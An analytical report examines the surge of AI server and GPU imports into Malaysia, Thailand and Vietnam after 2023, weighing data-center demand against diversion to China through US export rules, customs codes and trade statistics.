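# The surge of AI server and GPU imports into Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam after 2023: data centers or diversion to China

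## What was imported, which rules applied and where the machines could go

Since 2023, Malaysia has imported billions of dollars' worth of computers used to train and run artificial intelligence, as have Thailand and Vietnam on a smaller scale. The main import is the AI server, a computer built around several AI chips, usually eight in one box or 72 in one rack, and sold as a unit. The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which here means the large data-center chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia, and not the much smaller ones in gaming PCs. The United States restricts the sale of these data-center chips to China, so purchases in Southeast Asia became a political matter. The machines may have gone into new data centers, above all in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. They may also have gone on to Chinese buyers whom US rules bar from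 having them.

Taiwan, where most of the machines come from, recorded $4.877 billion of such shipments to Malaysia in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The April figure of $2.74 billion was up 3,400% from 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Both outlets relied on one X user, who had taken the numbers from Taiwan's official trade statistics. They called the goods GPU imports, although the customs heading also covers other computers.

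### Two readings of the same figures

Malaysia's ministers treat the servers as equipment for an industry they have courted for years. The country has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Approvals rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, as Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). By the end of September, approvals for the year had reached RM123.5 billion, roughly US$30 billion, across 86 projects, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the number of data centers at 117. With that much construction under way, one would expect billions of dollars in server imports. But approved investment may not all be spent, and part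 of it pays for land, buildings and power lines.

A banker told Teoh that data-center operators still see more demand than they can supply. Nvidia allows its cloud partners to sell up to 49% of their services to Chinese customers and asks for some information about who those customers are. These terms suit machines that stay where they are and that customers use over a network.

In a letter to the US commerce secretary, Republican senator Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion". Diversion here means physically moving controlled chips to a user or country that US rules forbid, regardless of the paperwork. The letter contains no import figures. But Cotton also gave Malaysian officials credit for cracking down, and proposed American help with screening the owners of new data-center companies, as well as software in the chips to guard against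 diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, agreed a year later. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) placed Malaysia and Thailand among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is a judgment about risk, not an estimate of how many chips have been diverted.

Trade analysts who suspect diversion rely mostly on timing. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* pointed out that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia began to accelerate right after Washington restricted advanced GPUs for China. But timing alone can't distinguish smuggling from renting. A Chinese company that can no longer import Nvidia's best chips can have them smuggled in, or it can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data center. Mustaffa reported that Chinese firms have rented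 this way since the first restrictions in 2022. Either response would raise Malaysia's imports in the same months. Tom's Hardware itself cited media reports that Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centers.

The Malaysian government cannot settle the matter from its own records either. In November 2026 its trade ministry was still checking with customs whether chips that had entered the country had since left. On 1 December Johari asked in parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said the government had asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

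### Why the trade shows up in Taiwan's books

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the data-center models. Other Taiwanese companies mount the chips on boards, add memory, networking and cooling, and build complete servers. A rack for Johor can fly directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. American export statistics don't include such a sale because nothing leaves the United States.

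The United States also imports AI servers, which helped its imports from Taiwan more than double in a year, to $24.7 billion in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan exports leapfrog China*. Taiwan's exports to all destinations reached a record $82.4 billion in August 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, and BusinessToday's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026) attributed the increase mainly to demand for AI hardware and semiconductors.

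Nvidia's accounts can be badly misleading about where its products go, because invoices go to whichever office handles the purchase. Fortune reported in March 2025 that customers who used Singapore as a billing location brought in about 18% of the company's revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1–2%. Customs declarations have to include a place for the goods, but traders declare those goods under HS codes, the international customs numbers, and no six-digit code separates AI servers from other computers.

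US export controls apply to these goods even though they never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to items that foreign factories make with US technology. The version for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Taiwanese company that ships Nvidia servers to Penang or Hanoi therefore has to check whether it needs a US license, and for most of the period the answer was different for the two cities.

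### Which shipments needed a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, while sales to Southeast Asia continued as before. Its next rule, of October 2023, took effect on 17 November and extended the license requirement to more countries, including Vietnam, as Tri Duc reported in *US restricts China's access to some NVIDIA chips, Vietnam consequently impacted* (2023), citing an Nvidia filing to investors. Under the same rule, any company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, has since needed a license to receive these chips anywhere in the world, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

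US regulations sort countries into lettered groups, and group D contains countries of concern to the US government. D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Vietnam is in D:1, for national-security concerns, and D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Its D:1 listing made it subject to the chip controls. Malaysia and Thailand were outside the groups that the 2023 rule covered.

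For three years, a Malaysian or American company could order any number of AI servers for Johor without a US license, but the Johor subsidiary of a Chinese company needed one. A buyer in Hanoi needed a license regardless of who owned it. The controls also cover re-export, the sending of imported goods on to another country, so none of these buyers could lawfully send the servers to China without American permission.

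In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers and would have ended licence-free shipment to Malaysia and Thailand. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and BIS never did. The rule still gave buyers a reason to stock up, because they had expected it to take effect on 15 May. The record month, April 2025, was the last full month before that date.

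The announcement in May also left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the Diffusion Rule had moved the ownership test for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations. Some traders wondered whether the test had lapsed with the rest of the rule, and BIS did not confirm that it still applied until 31 May 2026. For about a year, some sellers may therefore have shipped to Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia believing they needed no license. BIS also said that bona fide data-center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

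Exports to Vietnam probably still required a license during the same interval. BIS had suspended only the rule's new requirements, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026), took the agency's reminder to mean that the earlier regulations remained in place. However, Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS "restores" the D:1 requirement in November 2026, which hints that the legal text was less clear than the policy. A careful exporter would have applied for a license throughout.

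Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips, but it does control shipments leaving the country. On 14 July 2025, the trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would require a permit, as reported in Bernama's *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports*. Four months earlier, the then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, had told the Financial Times that Washington wanted every Nvidia shipment monitored.

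The directive behind the announcement is narrower in one respect. It relies on a catch-all clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act. On a plain reading, an exporter must give the required 30 days' notice only if it knows or suspects that the chips may serve activities connected with weapons of mass destruction, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, and an individual up to ten years in prison. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, left open whether chips for a Chinese technology company's ordinary AI work would attract scrutiny. It added that a permit application must include a re-export license from the country of origin, so a Malaysian permit for Nvidia chips depends on an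 American license. If the ministry applies the directive as lawyers read it, permit records will not cover all the chips that have left Malaysia.

Advanced chips could be shipped to Malaysia and Thailand without a license until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule began requiring one for those two countries, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. A second part of the rule, on remote access, concerns data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A large exclusion from the license requirement covers chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports. Google can therefore keep importing without a license for its project in Malaysia, which Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim valued at US$15 billion. A Malaysian operator such as the conglomerate YTL must apply for a license if it buys chips for itself.

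Malaysia has told data-center operators to comply with US export rules. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that his government would accept American conditions on what US companies produce in Malaysia, but not conditions that would keep Chinese companies from investing there, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

Vietnam has been trying to get off the US restricted technology list. In February 2026 President Donald Trump told the country's leader, To Lam, that he would instruct US agencies to remove it, according to the Vietnamese government's account in The Star's *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi* (2026). Removal still requires technical review, clearance between agencies and formal rulemaking, which the US-ASEAN Business Council, in *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026), expected to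 take many months. At the end of August a Vietnamese deputy prime minister was still asking the US to act, VietNamNet reported in *Đề nghị Mỹ xem xét công nhận Việt Nam* (2026). The November rule then restored the license requirement for D:1 countries to the regulations.

| In force from | Measure | Malaysia | Thailand | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First US controls on AI chips for China | No US license | No US license | No US license |
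| 17 November 2023 | More countries; ownership test | License only for Chinese-owned buyers | License only for Chinese-owned buyers | License |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | No change in practice | No change in practice | No change in practice |
| 14 July 2025 | Malaysian permit for AI chips leaving the country | Permit to leave, of disputed scope | Not affected | Not affected |
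| 19 November 2026 | Five-country license requirement; D:1 requirement restored | License, except for US-headquartered companies | License, except for US-headquartered companies | License, as a D:1 country |

These differences affect what can be inferred from an import figure. A shipment of Nvidia servers to Malaysia in 2025 was in most cases lawful on arrival, and its arrival doesn't show what happened to the servers afterward. Every controlled chip that entered Vietnam after November 2023 should have had a license, so a large volume without known licenses would be suspicious in itself.

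### Where an imported machine can end up

A machine that enters a country has to go somewhere, and there are only so many places. Over any period the following sum should hold:

*imports = machines installed + servers assembled and exported + stock + machines diverted*

Machines count as installed once they are in a data center in the country. The second term covers servers that contract manufacturers assemble from imported parts, often for customers abroad, and finished machines that their owners lawfully re-export. The stock term is the change over the period in goods held in warehouses or in halls that don't have electricity yet. A server bought in the rush of April 2025 and installed a year later therefore adds to this term in the first year and subtracts from it in the second. The remainder has left for destinations that US rules forbid.

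In an April 2025 post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, the writer wondered whether the surge reflected a rush to import before the May deadline or just processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere. A rush would mean that buyers were building up stock, while processing could mean assembly for export or diversion to China.

All the terms need the same unit, but customs offices count dollars, data center operators count megawatts, and prosecutors tend to count chips. Assembly also complicates the calculation, because a finished server is worth more than its imported parts. Subtracting the full export value from the imports therefore removes too much and may hide a real diversion.

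Nobody observes the last term, diversion, directly, except in cases that reach a court or a customs inspection. Analysts have to estimate the other three terms and subtract them from imports, so any errors in those estimates carry over to the remainder. In a hypothetical case, a country imports $10 billion of servers, of which $6 billion are installed, $2 billion are re-exported by assemblers and $1 billion are in warehouses. That leaves $1 billion for diversion. If the figure for installed machines could be off by 20% in either direction, the remainder could be anywhere from slightly below zero to $2.2 billion.

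Remote access belongs under "installed", because when a company in Beijing rents GPUs in a Johor data center, the chips stay in Johor and draw Malaysian power. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. For someone in Washington who worries about Chinese AI models, rented chips may matter about as much as smuggled ones. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented its new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the older controls on physical shipment. But the sum counts rented and smuggled chips separately, so evidence that Chinese firms use most of a Malaysian data center raises the estimate of how much they benefit from the imports without changing the estimate of diversion.

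A Chinese-owned company that took delivery of chips in Johor without the necessary license is a forbidden user, so the chips are legally diverted even though they never left Malaysia. To count each machine only once, this report counts the machines containing those chips as installed and uses "diverted" only for machines that have gone abroad.

Transit cargo passes through a Malaysian port or free zone on its way to another country without entering the Malaysian market, and Malaysia's import statistics often exclude it. Accounting for every recorded import would therefore not reveal chips smuggled this way. Taiwan's records might still include them if the exporter had declared Malaysia as the destination.

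## Measuring the rise in shipments to Malaysia

Customs offices in Taiwan, the United States and Malaysia all record AI server shipments to Malaysia, but their totals differ by billions of dollars. Any import figure therefore depends on which of the three sources an analyst uses, which HS codes they add up and which months they compare. Much of the alarm in 2025 came from these choices, which most readers never saw.

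### Whose records to use

Estimates usually start with Taiwan's export data, because most of the machines ship from there and the data come out quickly. The press had the April 2025 total by 12 May. But Taiwanese customs records the exporter's declared destination, so it may count a server flown to Singapore and then trucked to Johor as an export to Singapore. The data also exclude servers shipped to Malaysia from factories in the United States, China or Mexico.

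American export records cover only what leaves the United States. Malaysian import records cover goods from every country and sort them by origin, so a Taiwanese server that came through Singapore should still count as Taiwanese, but these records often leave out transit cargo. Malaysia also includes freight and insurance in the value of its imports, which exporters' figures normally exclude, and publishes the totals in ringgit, so exchange rates affect comparisons with dollar figures. The ringgit rose 6.7% against the dollar in 2025, according to World's Top Exports' *Malaysia’s Top 10 Imports*, which puts the growth of Malaysia's total imports at 13.4% in dollars. In ringgit, they grew only 6.2%, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026).

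### Which codes to count

The four-digit HS heading 8471 covers computers of all kinds, from cheap laptops to AI servers, and heading 8473 covers their parts. Six-digit codes divide these headings into narrower categories.

No trade code isolates AI servers, so analysts have to choose which codes to count. The World Trade Organization's list of AI-related goods has about 100 product lines, including raw silicon and chipmaking equipment, and covers about 15% of world trade. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, uses only three codes, which cover about 2% of world trade.

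| HS code | Official description, shortened | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | A complete Nvidia DGX server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | An Nvidia HGX baseboard, which holds a server's GPUs |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories | A graphics card |

This set leaves out laptops, which have their own code, 8471.30, but still includes ordinary office servers, gaming cards and spare parts. It also omits GPUs shipped as loose chips, which traders declare as integrated circuits. The United States has a ten-digit code just for GPUs, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far below what TSMC's output for Nvidia would imply. They attribute this gap to most GPUs crossing the border already mounted on boards or inside servers.

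A shipment of loose GPUs would be very hard to spot in Malaysia's import data. The country packages and tests chips for Intel and others, and processors and controllers (code 8542.31) were its largest import product in 2024, at $23.0 billion, according to the WTO's *Malaysia*.

Adding the three codes together also avoids errors caused by customs offices, which often disagree about which code applies. In July 2025 Taiwan recorded $13.3 billion of exports to the United States under the three codes, close to the $12.9 billion of imports from Taiwan that the United States recorded. But the United States put $8.9 billion under 8471.50 and Taiwan only $3.9 billion, as the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* shows. Comparing that code alone would make it seem that $5 billion of servers were missing from Taiwan's export records.

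The same confusion probably affects trade with Malaysia. In Taiwan's records of shipments to Malaysia, 8471.80 seems to be the main code. In 2024 Malaysia recorded imports from all countries of $5.5 billion under 8471.50 and $4.3 billion under 8473.30. Code 8471.80 was not among its ten largest import products, so imports under that code were below $3.9 billion.

### The Taiwanese series from 2023 to 2026

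Taiwan's shipments of computers and computer parts to Malaysia were still small in 2023. Taiwan exported $14.8 billion of goods to Malaysia that year, according to the Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), a trade-data site. More than half of that was integrated circuits. Parts for computers and office machines ranked third, at $568 million, and complete computers ranked lower. Computers and parts together were therefore worth less than $1.14 billion, or under $0.1 billion a month.

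Shipments jumped in December 2023 and averaged about $0.41 billion a month in 2024. In the first four months of 2025 the average was $1.61 billion.

| Period | Computers and parts, per month | All goods, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under $0.1 billion | $1.23 billion |
| 2024 | $0.41 billion | – |
| January 2025 | $1.12 billion | – |
| February 2025 | $0.63 billion | – |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion | – |
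| April 2025 | $2.74 billion | $4.24 billion |
| April 2026 | – | $3.83 billion |
| May 2026 | – | $3.46 billion |

The computer figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the X user whose post the trade press picked up, but they can be checked against Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia. Those exports came to $3.83 billion in April 2026, $412 million less than a year earlier, according to OEC's *Data Insights*, so the total for April 2025 was $4.24 billion. Subtracting the $2.74 billion in the X post leaves $1.50 billion for everything else, somewhat more than Taiwan's entire monthly exports to Malaysia in 2023. If exporters had merely begun to declare chips or other goods as computers, that remainder would have shrunk, so the increase was real.

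The same subtraction gives only a rough estimate for 2026. If other goods still came to about $1.5 billion a month, Taiwan shipped some $2.3 billion of computers and parts to Malaysia in April 2026 and $2.0 billion in May. Both amounts are below the record but above the average for early 2025. Integrated circuits were the largest item in this trade, and if chip shipments have grown since, the true figures for computers are lower.

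### What went wrong in the claims of 2025

The most repeated figure was a 3,400% increase, which compares March and April 2025 with the same months of 2023, before the boom. An increase of that size means 35 times as much, so the 2023 bases were about $56 million for March and $78 million for April. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gave a rise of 55,117% for March over the same two years, from a base of $3.4 million. For March, both percentages correspond to an increase of about $1.9 billion in monthly shipments. They differ because the two series use different sets of codes, and the second set started from a much smaller base. The second series rose by 366% between March 2024 and March 2025.

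Then there are the dollar values. Press reports gave three for March 2025:

| Figure for March 2025 | Where it appeared | March 2024 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.874 billion | Tom's Hardware, April 2025 | $402 million | $3.4 million |
| $1.96 billion | Tom's Hardware, May 2025, from the X post | – | about $56 million |
| $2.401 billion | TrendForce, May 2025 | $161 million | – |

The lowest figure, $3.4 million, probably covers code 8471.80 alone. It looks too small to include every laptop, disk drive and server that Taiwan sold to Malaysia in a month, and Lennart Heim, the AI chip researcher whom Tom's Hardware credited with the discovery, named 8471.80 in his own post. Tom's Hardware described the figure as exports of "computer systems" and wrote that Taiwan publishes data only for whole headings, but the Federal Reserve economists obtained Taiwanese export data by six-digit code.

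The X post seems to have used a wider set of codes. Tom's Hardware reported parts separately, at $27.0 million in March 2023 and $60.8 million in March 2025. The lowest series plus parts is still about $25 million below the X post's figure in both months. A third code with a small and steady trade would account for the difference, and 8471.50 is the obvious candidate. If so, nearly all of the growth was in 8471.80.

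The $2.401 billion can't come from a broader set of codes that includes everything in the $1.874 billion, because its figure for a year earlier is lower, at $161 million against $402 million. The most likely explanation is that the month was mislabeled. TrendForce called its number the latest available and published it on 12 May, when the April data were already out. If $2.401 billion is the April value of 8471.80, it is consistent with the X post's larger total of $2.74 billion for that month, just as $1.874 billion is consistent with the post's $1.96 billion for March. The match is imperfect, because parts and other computers would have had to jump from under $0.1 billion in March to over $0.3 billion in April. Only the original Taiwanese tables could confirm the explanation.

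If 8471.80 dominates the series, the usual objection that the figures are full of laptops is weak. Heim thought the pattern was consistent with AI chips, and few other goods could account for such a large rise in so short a time. But the label "GPU imports" is imprecise, because the code covers "other units", which could be finished servers, boards with eight GPUs or goods unrelated to AI. The difference between boards and finished servers matters a lot in Malaysia, where factories assemble servers.

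TrendForce also relayed a comparison between Malaysia's imports and Nvidia's revenue. The imports came to $5.33 billion from February to April 2025, which the comparison put at 13% of the $43 billion in revenue that Nvidia expected that quarter. The correct figure is 12.4%. More importantly, Malaysia's share of Nvidia's sales must have been lower than that, because a server's customs value includes memory, ordinary processors, power supplies and the assembler's margin, much of which never reaches Nvidia.

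### What Malaysia and the United States recorded

Malaysia's own records also show a large increase, though a less dramatic one. In 2025 the country imported $18.3 billion of computers from all sources, 78.8% more than in 2024, and $7.1 billion of computer parts, up 57.4%, according to World's Top Exports. Combined, these imports rose by $10.7 billion.

Not all of these computers are AI servers, and most didn't come from Taiwan. The data vendor TradeInt published a split by supplier, which ysabelle (2026), in *Malaysia Import Data 2025*, presented as covering the whole year. Its total of about $308 billion for all imports matches what Malaysia bought from January to November, so December appears to be missing. Of $17.6 billion in computers under heading 8471, the percentages in this split imply:

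- about $8.5 billion from China
- about $4.7 billion from Taiwan
- about $3.7 billion from the United States

The Chinese share probably includes many laptops and office PCs. The American share is nearly as large as the Taiwanese one, so using Taiwan's exports as the whole import term risks leaving out a large part of it. The American share is also the best available guide to how much the United States itself sends. Malaysia's imports of all American goods grew by only 4.7% in 2025, against 33.0% for Taiwanese goods, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Perdagangan Malaysia 2025 merekodkan prestasi tertinggi melepasi nilai RM3 trilion* (2026). OEC's *Data Insights* reported that in February 2026 imports from the United States were RM1.77 billion lower than a year earlier, while those from Taiwan were RM3.35 billion higher.

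The Taiwanese and Malaysian records are hard to reconcile. According to the X post, Taiwan shipped $6.45 billion of computers and parts to Malaysia from January to April 2025. According to TradeInt, Malaysia received about $4.7 billion of computers and $3.2 billion of parts from Taiwan from January to November. If both figures were complete, Taiwan would have shipped only $1.4 billion in the seven months after April, or $0.2 billion a month. Such a large drop should have noticeably reduced total trade, yet Malaysia's imports of all Taiwanese goods were still RM10.1 billion in November and RM11.8 billion in December, not far below the year's monthly average of RM12.1 billion.

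Differences in classification could explain much of the gap. Malaysia recorded about $17.5 billion of integrated circuits from Taiwan in those eleven months, more than twice what Taiwan had exported to it in all of 2023, and that figure may include some GPU boards. Chips that reached Malaysia through other countries but count as Taiwanese by origin would also raise it. A more troubling possibility is that some servers passed through Malaysia as transit cargo and never entered its import statistics. An analyst could distinguish these explanations with shipment-level records from both countries, but not with annual totals.

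The safe range for the import term is therefore wide. Taiwan's records alone support at least $6.45 billion for four months of 2025. The Malaysian total of $25.4 billion for computers and parts is close to a ceiling for the whole year, unless traders declared servers under other codes or kept them in transit. Treating that ceiling as the value of AI servers will make far too many machines appear unaccounted for.

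### Why the peak came in the spring of 2025

If buyers were rushing to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, shipments should have risen before 15 May 2025 and fallen afterward. They clearly rose. The monthly series in the press stops too early to show whether they then fell, but OEC lists the largest year-on-year declines in Taiwan's exports for May 2026. The smallest decline listed is $43 million, and Malaysia is not on the list. If the list includes every decline of at least that size, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in May 2025 can't have been much above $3.5 billion, at least $0.7 billion less than in April.

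The pattern was similar in other countries. World imports under the three codes rose from $35.4 billion in February 2025 to $52.3 billion in March, and de Soyres and colleagues attributed part of the first-quarter surge to early purchases. Taiwan's exports under the codes to countries other than the United States then fell from 14.0% of its GDP in the first quarter to 9.4% in the second. The economists cautioned that suppliers may have shifted some of those goods to American customers.

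Taiwan's exports to Malaysia were only 10% below their peak a year later. If buyers had only been rushing to beat the deadline, a long slump should have followed, because they would already have made their later purchases. The deadline therefore probably moved some purchases forward without creating most of the demand.

Nvidia's new Blackwell generation of chips arrived around the same time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group's estimate of chip smuggling, describes a case in which Blackwell chips were already being sold in April 2025. They cost more than the older H100 chips. The report values 10,000 H100s at $250 million, or $25,000 each, and a batch of mostly Blackwell chips at about $34,000 each. A complete switch to Blackwell would add roughly a third to the value of the same number of chips. That increase is too small to explain monthly shipments worth four times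 the 2024 average, but it means import values overstate the growth in the number of chips.

The opening dates of new data centers fit the timing of the shipments reasonably well. Alibaba Cloud opened its third Malaysian data center in July 2025, and Microsoft planned to open a group of three by mid-year, according to Reuters reporting cited by TrendForce (2025). Operators need their servers before opening, so deliveries in March and April would make sense. Server makers had also started production in Johor by the end of 2024, and their factories import boards and parts.

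With so few large buyers, a single project can move the monthly total. TradeInt reported that ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary imported $5.09 billion of goods in 2025, but didn't say what they were. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quoted. The total for February 2025 was little more than half of January's, which may be because the month fell between big deliveries.

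In April 2025, Washington also restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The restriction can hardly have caused the April record, because the surge to Malaysia was well under way in March and companies usually order servers long before delivery. It did give Chinese buyers more reason to look for smuggled chips.

Malaysia's July 2025 permit requirement for AI chips leaving the country offers a better test of diversion. It should have deterred smugglers but made little difference to data-center operators, so imports should have dropped if smugglers had been the main buyers. Malaysia's imports of all Taiwanese goods averaged RM12.3 billion a month from January to October 2025 and RM10.9 billion in November and December. They then recovered to RM12.9 billion in January 2026, according to OEC's *Insights for Malaysia*, and RM12.5 billion in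 February. The lack of a lasting drop is weak evidence against the idea that diversion drove most of the trade, because these totals include many goods besides chips and smugglers may have ignored the permit requirement.

Only twelve days of November 2026 fell under the new American license requirement. If shipments drop after that, the size of the drop will indicate how much of the trade depended on buyers who can't get a license. Some of those buyers would be smugglers, but others would be Malaysian or Chinese cloud companies that intended to keep the machines in Johor.

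### How much of the rise is particular to Malaysia

AI hardware imports were growing almost everywhere, which explains part of Malaysia's increase. World imports under the three codes were $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. The United States and China account for most of that growth. Imports in the rest of the world rose by only about 26%, according to the Federal Reserve's monthly data.

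One way to isolate the Malaysian part of the increase is to compare Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia with world trade. World imports in the first four months of 2025 ran 33% above their 2024 average. If Taiwan's shipments of computers and parts to Malaysia had grown at that rate, they would have totaled about $2.2 billion in those months. They totaled $6.45 billion, so about $4.3 billion, or two-thirds, was particular to Malaysia. If the comparison starts in 2023, almost all of the increase is particular to Malaysia, but that result is less informative because the starting value was tiny.

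The difference is smaller in Malaysia's own records. Imports of computers and parts grew by 72% in 2025, not much faster than the world total for the first half of the year, but far faster than the 26% for countries other than the United States and China. The Malaysian figure includes laptops and other ordinary goods, so imports of AI servers alone may have grown considerably faster.

Malaysia remained a small buyer on a world scale. Its purchases from Taiwan equaled a little over 1% of world imports under the three codes in 2024, and about 6% even in the record month of April 2025.

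By 2026 Taiwan's exports to Malaysia were no longer keeping pace with its exports overall. Taiwan's total exports rose 44.2% in the first eight months of the year, to $574.3 billion, and data-processing machines made up a third of them, according to *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026). That works out at about $24 billion of such machines a month. Malaysia's share of Taiwan's total exports fell from 8.7% in April 2025 to 5.7% in April 2026 and 4.4% in May. Taiwan's exports to Singapore reached $9.5 billion in May 2026, $6.8 billion more than a year before. Some of those goods may have been on their way to Johor, in which case Taiwan's figures for Malaysia now understate what the country receives.

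## Measuring the rise in shipments to Thailand and Vietnam

Thailand bought more computers from Taiwan than Malaysia did in 2023, when Malaysia's purchases were still small, and was not far behind in 2024. The National Statistical Office's *Statistical Yearbook Thailand 2025* (2025) puts Thai imports of computers from Taiwan at 3.6 billion baht in 2022, 62.5 billion in 2023 and 138.1 billion in 2024, or about $0.1 billion, $1.8 billion and $3.9 billion at roughly 35 baht to the dollar. According to figures relayed by TrendForce, Taiwan's shipments of computers and parts to Malaysia rose from below $1.14 billion in 2023 to $4.877 billion in 2024. The public figures for Vietnam are too coarse to show whether anything similar happened there.

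Thailand's figures are not exactly comparable with Malaysia's, which come from Taiwan's export records and include parts. Thailand's come from its own import records, cover "computers and accessories" and seem to leave out most parts. Monthly Taiwanese exports to Thailand and Vietnam under the same three HS codes would be much better evidence than either country's own categories, but published summaries of Taiwan's trade are often broader still. TASC's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics February 2026* (2026), for instance, put Taiwan's exports of all goods to eleven Southeast Asian countries at $10.2 billion that month, 32% more than a year earlier.

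### What Thailand bought, and from whom

"Computers and accessories" includes laptops and other office equipment, so the total alone is weak evidence of AI imports. The split by supplier is more useful. Imports from China, where most laptops come from, hardly changed, at 103 billion baht in 2022, 98 billion in 2023 and 110 billion in 2024. Taiwan accounted for 97% of the category's growth in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Imports from Mexico, where Taiwanese manufacturers also assemble servers, rose sevenfold in 2024, though only to about $0.2 billion. AI hardware fits this pattern well, and it is hard to think of an ordinary product that would produce it.

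But the hardware may not have been for Thai data centers. Thailand also has server factories, and in 2023 it exported $1.09 billion of goods under 8471.50, the code for complete servers, according to TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)*. Some of the Taiwanese goods were probably boards and half-finished machines for those factories. The largest known data-center commitments came later, so factories explain the first jump better than data centers do. Diversion would also fit the timing, since Thailand was outside the US license requirement. Importers may also have begun to declare as computers some boards that they had previously declared as parts.

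The United States directly supplied only 4.9 billion baht of Thailand's computer imports in 2024, or 1.6% of the total. Leaving out American shipments therefore matters much less for Thailand than for Malaysia, where they were nearly as large as shipments from Taiwan in 2025.

The share of Thailand's chip imports that comes from the United States doesn't measure its exposure to US controls, because the controls also apply to Nvidia servers that ship from Taiwan, which supplied 45% of Thailand's computers in 2024. This makes a reassurance from the Thai commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, unconvincing. On 18 November 2026 the minister said the new US license requirement might not affect Thailand much because only 0.7% of its chip imports came from the United States. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site, reported the remark and also gave a preliminary share of 6–7% under the HS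 codes in the American notice, but didn't explain the difference. The minister added that import shares were not enough to judge the effect, because the rule also covers renting chips and serving customers in other countries.

### The Thai monthly record

TPSO, the trade policy office of Thailand's commerce ministry, publishes a wider category that combines computers, equipment and parts from all countries. These imports were $15.6 billion in 2025, only 4.1% more than in 2024, and $12.2 billion in the first seven months of 2026, up 25.1%. The tables give values for recent months and their year-on-year growth, so one can calculate the values for the same months of 2025. An earlier TPSO table covers April and May.

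| Period | Thai imports of computers and parts, per month |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.25 billion |
| January–March 2025 | $1.19 billion |
| April 2025 | $1.50 billion |
| May 2025 | $2.27 billion |
| June 2025 | $1.16 billion |
| July 2025 | $1.21 billion |
| August–December 2025 | $1.17 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $1.43 billion |
| April 2026 | $1.90 billion |
| May 2026 | $2.12 billion |
| June 2026 | $1.77 billion |
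| July 2026 | $2.07 billion |

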